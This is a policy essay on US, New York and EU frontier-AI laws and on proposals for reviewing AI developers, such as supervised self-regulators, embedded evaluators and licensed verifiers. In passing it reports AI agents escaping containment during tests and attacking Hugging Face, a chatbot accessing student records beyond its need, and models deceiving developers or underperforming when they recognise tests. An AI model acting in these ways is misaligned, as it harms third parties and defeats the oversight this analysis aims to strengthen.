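METR and other nonprofit evaluators can work with a developer only if the developer agrees. Laws passed since 2024 have changed this only slightly. They require developers of the most capable models to write safety plans, follow them and report certain incidents, but they rarely state how safe a model has to be.

### The main laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. Before releasing such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with more than $500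 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, they normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has enacted a related law, SB 315.

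The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

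| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25, or chosen by the Commission |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Safety plan | Published and binding | Published and binding | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a report on each model |
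| Outside review | Not required | Not required | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Fixed rules, safety plans and outside review

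The fixed rules in these laws are mostly thresholds and deadlines that determine which companies have duties and when reports are due. None of the three laws contains a limit comparable to the minimum wall thickness for a gas cylinder. An equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at a specified hacking test.

Under SB 53, each developer decides which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in Nolan and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The developer's plan is at least binding, unlike plans under the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. But because a developer can be fined for breaking its plan, it has a reason to keep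 the plan vague.

Outside review is the weakest part of these requirements. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to use any. The EU's Code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Frontier AI already has a shortage of reviewers, and under the second exception that shortage can excuse a company from review.

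Lawmakers had a good reason to avoid technical limits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A limit based on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, for instance, would have been out of date within months.

But uncertainty about technical limits does not explain why the American laws require so little in other respects, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan without knowing what the ideal plan would be. Mission Local reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable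 incidents to those that actually cause harm. These were political concessions, and the narrower reporting rule soon mattered.

### A threshold that has aged

Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts and officials can check it against records. It also used to be a reasonable guide to which models were most capable.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

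Under SB 53, a model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since "most" implies that at least one of its models was above the threshold. But the law would not require a release report on its smaller models, or an incident report if one of them escaped. A newcomer that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under the law. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning towards the compute total, so some models may be closer to the threshold than Kaplan's statement suggests.

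The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of these models, but it may not for long. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below both thresholds.

The European Commission can change its computing threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though the same clause requires them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

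A simple alternative would be to base coverage on how much a company spends on AI. Spending is also easy to check, and a developer that trains many efficient models would still be covered. The FRONTIER Act has spending thresholds, but they apply only to companies that have already crossed the computing threshold.

### When to move from principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the law on frontier AI should be. The law can set either principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", or rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a named procedure. The trade-off between them is much like the one Kaplow describes between rules and standards.

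Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The law should probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The case for detailed rules grows stronger as these assumptions stop being true.

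METR has doubts about its own methods, so any numerical limit on misalignment would be a guess. Containment of AI agents during tests is easier to regulate. California's attorney general alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, escape is now a known hazard. A regulator could reasonably require live monitoring of hacking tests, complete logs and a tested way to shut the agents down, even though it could not specify how to build an aligned model.

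The American states have followed only the first part of the advice. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Close supervision of frontier developers would be unusually affordable. Kaplow's argument for rules depends on there being many similar cases, but few companies build frontier models, so a well-staffed regulator could study each one in depth.

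### Compliance and enforcement so far

ARI, an advocacy group, predicted that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year roughly matched that prediction. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required.

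The group made a broader complaint in September. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under a separate framework, which does not cover loss of control, and said it was confident that it complied with the law.

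On the published evidence, the complaint looks strong, because anyone can check whether a tier appears in a document. Even if a court agreed, the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million, less than 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties. The maximum European penalty for a company with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million.

The incident reporting rules failed in their first major case. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) traces this to the definition of a reportable incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth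 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Officials would often need an incident report to learn whether these conditions are met, but the law requires a report only when they are. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but not an escape in which the agents harmed only OpenAI's own systems.

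Reporting duties are similarly uncertain in Europe. OpenAI filed a serious incident report there that the AI Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Near misses can also go unrecorded. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault as an ordinary bug, and no rule required them to record it.

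California's strongest action so far relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November, and the title page of his complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. Still, the case shows that an attorney general can sue a company for withholding information, an advantage over a reviewer such as METR, which agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards and response out of its own investigation of the attack.

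Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They see the law as a way out of a dilemma between acting too early, which could entrench bad policies, and waiting, which could leave the public exposed. It lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. They call this a critical first step, but say California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also list basic choices the state has yet to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

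This defence is reasonable if the evidence reaches the government. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible state assembly committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. After eight months, a law meant to produce evidence should have produced enough to tell.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add the outside review that SB 53 lacks. Its duties increase with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

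- Any developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.
- A developer that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would publish a binding framework and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year.
- One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether its safety measures are good enough.

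News reports describe this as placing evaluators inside the companies. According to the summary, verifiers would have access to unredacted materials and records "at any time", but it does not say that they would work on site. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

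The bill therefore meets several of the conditions for effective peer review, including access, sanctions and a public backstop. Its main weakness is that developers would choose their own verifiers, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Licensing reduces this problem because a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. A verifier that had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy would be exempt from this penalty, which gives verifiers a reason to document problems.

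The standard verifiers would apply is also open to dispute. Under it, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $200 billion to society would pass with a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Many people would not accept that risk, especially if they received little of the benefit.

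The Foundation for American Innovation argues that relying on outside experts for technical decisions will help the law outlast its size thresholds. That is probably right, but the backstop depends on the Secretary, a political appointee. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that the Trump administration does not share the industry's view of the risks. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, so a reluctant Secretary could leave the public with less protection than the states might have provided. The bill would leave in place general laws like those in California's suit.

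Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan as a sponsor. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, also a Democrat, pressed for a September committee session and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI endorsed the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

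## Proposals for reviewing frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body together, but without the federal supervision Hassabis had asked for. Others have proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, having rivals test each other's models, or licensing private regulators that compete for developers' business.

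### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google had published a version of the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which separates the national security risks of frontier AI from the effects of AI in everyday use and proposes a special regulator for frontier AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, industry would fund the regulator, a federal agency would supervise it, and industry and independent representatives would govern it.

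In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the board include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would check for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every three months and eventually write its own in secret, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions.

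Under this plan, a model would count as frontier based on its benchmark scores, regardless of the computing power used to train it. That would cover the efficient models that fall below the compute threshold in California's law. But a developer could try to keep a model's scores just under the cutoff, and a model that recognises tests might score low without anyone intending it.

Thirty days is also a short time for a review. METR needed eleven weeks for its November assessment of Anthropic alone, which mainly covered one question. A month is enough to run tests that the body already has, but probably not to study how a developer trained the model. By then the developer may also have been using the model internally for some time.

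Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay, news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

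The companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The latest detailed reports date from late September, when the working group had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and was considering candidates for chief executive. It hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

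According to Stan, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said who would appoint its board, what its reviewers would see or what it could do to a member that failed. Certification could matter most, because whoever certifies auditors can influence how strict they are. In offshore drilling, that power went to a centre inside the industry's own lobby.

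### How FINRA works

The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers fund it, and most could hardly do business without belonging to it, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Such bodies can investigate their members, fine them and exclude them from the market.

FINRA does all this under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that the SEC can delete FINRA's rules or add to them, and that a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. Even if all 10 industry governors vote together, they need two public governors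 for a majority.

Supervision of self-regulators in finance used to be looser. The Cato Institute recounts that they fell short of what regulation required, and that Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. The history of brokers therefore supports supervised self-regulation, but it also shows the risk of supervising too lightly.

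If examiners found a developer running AI agents without the monitoring it promised, a body like FINRA could order the developer to fix the problem and fine it if it refused. If the fine did not work, the federal supervisor could suspend the model. An unsupervised body could write to the company, publish its findings or expel it. An expelled developer could keep selling its models, because no law requires it to belong.

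In DeMarzo and colleagues' model of brokers, the threat of government action makes a self-regulator stricter. For AI, the federal threat is currently weak. On 29 September six companies, including Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". California's suit against OpenAI is a more credible threat, but it concerns one company's conduct and does not set a standard for the others.

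### A federally supervised version

Thomas, who proposed a self-regulator for AI in April, has given the most detailed account of what a supervised one would need. Every frontier developer would have to belong to it. The body's own staff would examine data selection, training and later monitoring, and models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's employees used them. The self-regulator would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

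To keep the self-regulator writing rules, the law could let the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This power corresponds to the threat in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of about 375, the same size as that of the nuclear industry's INPO, would then cost about $375 million a year, more than three times INPO's whole budget. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. If customers spent $400 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would be enough. This would prevent any single developer from cutting off the money, the way the accountants' institute cut off funding for its own oversight board.

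Choosing a supervisor is the harder problem. Bessent's plan reportedly named the SEC, which knows self-regulators well but cannot judge whether a model helps to make a biological weapon. Thomas would instead build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small group of specialists in the Commerce Department. He accepts that any supervisor will follow the party in power, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore proposes a self-regulatory board whose members only the board can remove. That would protect the body from some political interference, but it could not make a reluctant supervisor punish anyone.

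Thomas admits that Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and higher salaries. He argues for a self-regulator because Congress has repeatedly granted them to self-regulators and never to an agency. This is a reasonable argument about politics, but it does not show that a self-regulator would review models better.

### Amodei's proposals

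Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wanted the law to go further than disclosure. In this June 2026 essay he proposed that an outside party test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the test results were bad enough. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei did not settle who would choose among the private organisations, although the trial in Gujarat suggests that who chooses could determine how honest their reports are.

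Amodei compared the system with aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison works well for the power to stop a release, but the FAA certified the 737 MAX without anyone having evaluated its faulty software as a whole. A test of four listed risks could similarly miss a danger that comes from a combination of them or from a risk not on the list.

In September, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. The first step of his plan was for every frontier developer to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Nolan describes the access as permanent in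 *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), but no law prevents Anthropic from ending it.

Embedded evaluators can observe things that testing before release would miss, such as a model in daily use inside the company or a training method that rewards deception. The main uncertainty is what happens after they find a problem. METR staff began this work in October. According to 春夏冬's report on the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, but publication is still the strongest step they can take. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors represent a public authority that can punish the bank.

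The plan's later steps are common safety standards and speed limits among developers in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned parts of the plan into five principles for legislation in November, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race he wants to slow. A general limit on the pace of development would help preserve its lead. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limit, but a weak argument against the evaluators, whom Anthropic let in before any rival had to do the same.

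### Rivals, levels of assurance and licensed regulators

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. This would need no new institution, the reviewers would be the people who know the technology best, and each company would presumably pay its own. But reviewers would have poor access, because companies guard information from competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's findings largely to keep them from other developers, so it would be unlikely to show a rival the same material.

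Leniency would be easier to prevent. The accountants' institute did not let two firms review each other, and four AI developers could follow the same rule by forming a ring in which each reviews the next and the last reviews the first. Somebody would still have to assign the reviews and act on the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that readers cannot tell how much a review is worth. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. This scale could be added to any of the other designs. For example, it would have helped readers see how much less evidence METR had for its October review of Anthropic than for its November assessment. A high level does not mean that the model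 is safe, because the levels describe how thoroughly the auditors investigated.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator, which could set requirements for the developer and inspect it. The regulators would compete to achieve the results at a lower cost, and any that failed would lose their licences. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly.

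This design gives developers a reason to shop for a lenient regulator, as American audit firms shopped for reviewers. The threat of losing their licences is supposed to keep regulators from being lenient, but it works only if the government can tell a lax regulator from a strict one. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year and those of a lax one 2%. After five years, the lax regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the strict one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' work directly, for instance by repeating some of their tests, and would need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

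### The designs compared

The table scores each proposal on the six conditions for effective peer review, based on the terms published by its supporters. It leaves out the levels of assurance because they measure reviews without assigning anyone to carry them out.

| Design | Shared losses | Competent reviewers | Reviewers the firm does not choose | Full access | Sanctions | Public backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
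| Standards Authority, as planned | Partial: members may also gain from a rival's accident | Good: industry money and skills | Unknown: board and reviewers not announced | Unknown | Unknown, and members could leave | Poor: no government oversight |
| FINRA-style body with a federal supervisor | Partial, but the supervisor can act for the public | Good, if it pays industry salaries | Good: its own staff examine members | Good in Thomas's version, mostly finished models in Hassabis's | Good: fines and suspensions | Good in law, weaker if the supervisor is reluctant |
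| Mandatory testing | Partial, but the government decides | Partial: few qualified testers | Good with a public agency, unknown with private testers | Partial: four listed risks | Good: blocked release | Good in law, with the same political risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Partial, but evaluators are not rivals | Partial: skilled but few | Poor: the company invites them | Good: close to an employee's | Poor: publication only | Poor until a law requires them |
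| Rivals testing each other | Partial, and a tester may gain from delay | Good: the most current knowledge | Poor, unless someone assigns them | Poor: trade secrets | Poor: publication only | Poor |
| Licensed private regulators | Partial, but regulators have licences to lose | Unknown: the market does not exist | Poor: firms choose from a list | Good, if the licence requires it | Good: legal powers | Good, if the government can judge their work |

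Adding up the scores would be misleading, because failing one condition can cancel success in the others. For example, embedded evaluators might find a serious fault but have no one to make the company fix it. A federal supervisor's strengths complement theirs, and the supervisor could appoint and pay the evaluators itself.

The scores for the Standards Authority are provisional. Two of its "unknown" scores would become "good" if its founders gave it an independent board and a contractual right to see training records. Its score in the last column would not change without government involvement.

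### The nuclear analogy

Simpson and colleagues, at Oxford, look to INPO as a model for frontier AI. In both industries, a few companies run the technology and know more about it than any government does, and an alarming accident brought them together. INPO opened nine months after Three Mile Island. If the Standards Authority opens in early 2027, it will do so about nine months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

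But INPO depended on utilities believing that an accident at one plant could close all the others. AI companies may have less to fear from each other's accidents and may even gain from them. Suppose an accident at one developer leads the government to restrict every frontier model, which costs each rival $10 billion, while customers leaving the responsible company bring each rival $4 billion. Each rival loses $6 billion overall, so a fix that lowers the yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point is worth $60 million a year to it. Without the restriction, each rival gains $4 billion from the accident, so the same fix costs it an expected $40 million a year.

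The evidence so far is mixed on whether trouble at one AI company spreads to its competitors. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model earlier in 2026, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal talks. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have done less damage to the rest of the industry. Two months after the attack, Karpf described Anthropic as profitable, preparing to go public and beating OpenAI.

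A larger accident would probably be different. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Utility executives reached a similar view after Three Mile Island, but AI companies can win one another's customers more easily than utilities could.

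Other parts of the analogy are weaker still. INPO's members share an insurer that expects them to belong to INPO, but AI developers have no such insurer. Regulation largely shielded the utilities from competition, so they could show each other their methods. INPO also compares similar reactors against practices tested over decades of operation, while methods for judging an AI model can go out of date within months.

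The analogy fits best where AI companies do the same kind of work as plant operators, such as controlling access, watching agents during tests, and responding to alarms. Visiting experts from other companies could compare these practices and spread the good ones without having to determine whether a model is aligned. But INPO has always had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Standards Authority would start without one.

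### Open-weight and Chinese developers

A body that reviews only its members' models does nothing about dangerous models from other developers. The most difficult case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, so a review has to happen before publication.

Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model in the American market, whether open or closed and wherever it was made. A Chinese company that sells to American businesses would have a reason to submit its models. One that gives its weights away would lose much less by refusing, and may not want to show an unreleased model to a body that its American competitors fund.

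Thomas therefore puts the duty on companies in the United States that run the models. Cloud providers could offer a foreign model only if the self-regulator had certified it. The federal supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company using a registered model would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Foreign developers would get no vote, because their staff could not obtain the security clearances that some tests require.

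This would work better for businesses than for individuals, who could still download the weights and run them on rented machines abroad. Thomas thinks that is acceptable because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. The argument is convincing for accidents in ordinary use, but much less so for biological weapons, where a single malicious user may be enough. In the long run he favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals, which would require governments to trust one another's testers.

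American developers can undergo review and still keep their lead. If they are six months ahead of an unreviewed competitor, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of that lead, and they can keep working on the next model during the review. A limit on the pace of research would reduce their lead far more, which is why Amodei treats agreement with other countries as part of the plan.

### Public authority, excluded rivals and antitrust law

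Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that self-regulation lacks public authority. This is a strong objection to the Standards Authority, which could not force outsiders to submit to it or members to stay. The best reply is that voluntary standards can gain authority later. American states wrote the engineers' boiler code into law, and Thomas suggests that the federal government could start by buying AI only from developers that follow approved standards. Until then, the standards would have less influence on the companies that most need them than on others.

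A second worry is that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. A review that costs $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups, but a newcomer would become subject to rules written by its competitors just as it began to threaten them. Thomas would let the supervisor decide who is covered and have member companies elect the industry's board members, so that no founder owns a seat. The Standards Authority has no such supervisor.

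Meta may have shared this worry. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body. Two weeks later Meta signed the White House Accord, so it was willing to promise its own controls but apparently not to let its rivals define them. Its opposition is partly self-interested, since Meta would avoid a reviewer, but it is also partly fair, because the three companies planning the Authority are its direct competitors. An independent majority on the board would address the concern about competitors, and compulsory membership would prevent Meta from avoiding review.

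Rules can also favour incumbents through what they leave out. Tech Policy Press argues that Google's plan helps define which harms count as an AI problem by sending extraordinary ones to a special regulator and leaving familiar ones under existing law. A narrow remit makes expert review more manageable, but the companies under review should not set its limits.

Finally, competitors that agree on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. AP reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit concerns statements about a slowdown, so it does not directly test whether companies may share a reviewer.

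A common test for hacking ability leaves each company free to build what it likes and may help customers compare products, whereas an agreement to release fewer or weaker models looks more like a cartel restricting supply, even if the motive is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support, and he has asked for a narrow waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work does not need to wait for one.

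Thomas thinks Congress should create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for shared tests and incident reports. If companies wanted to limit the pace of development, they would be much safer legally following a rule that a public authority had approved.
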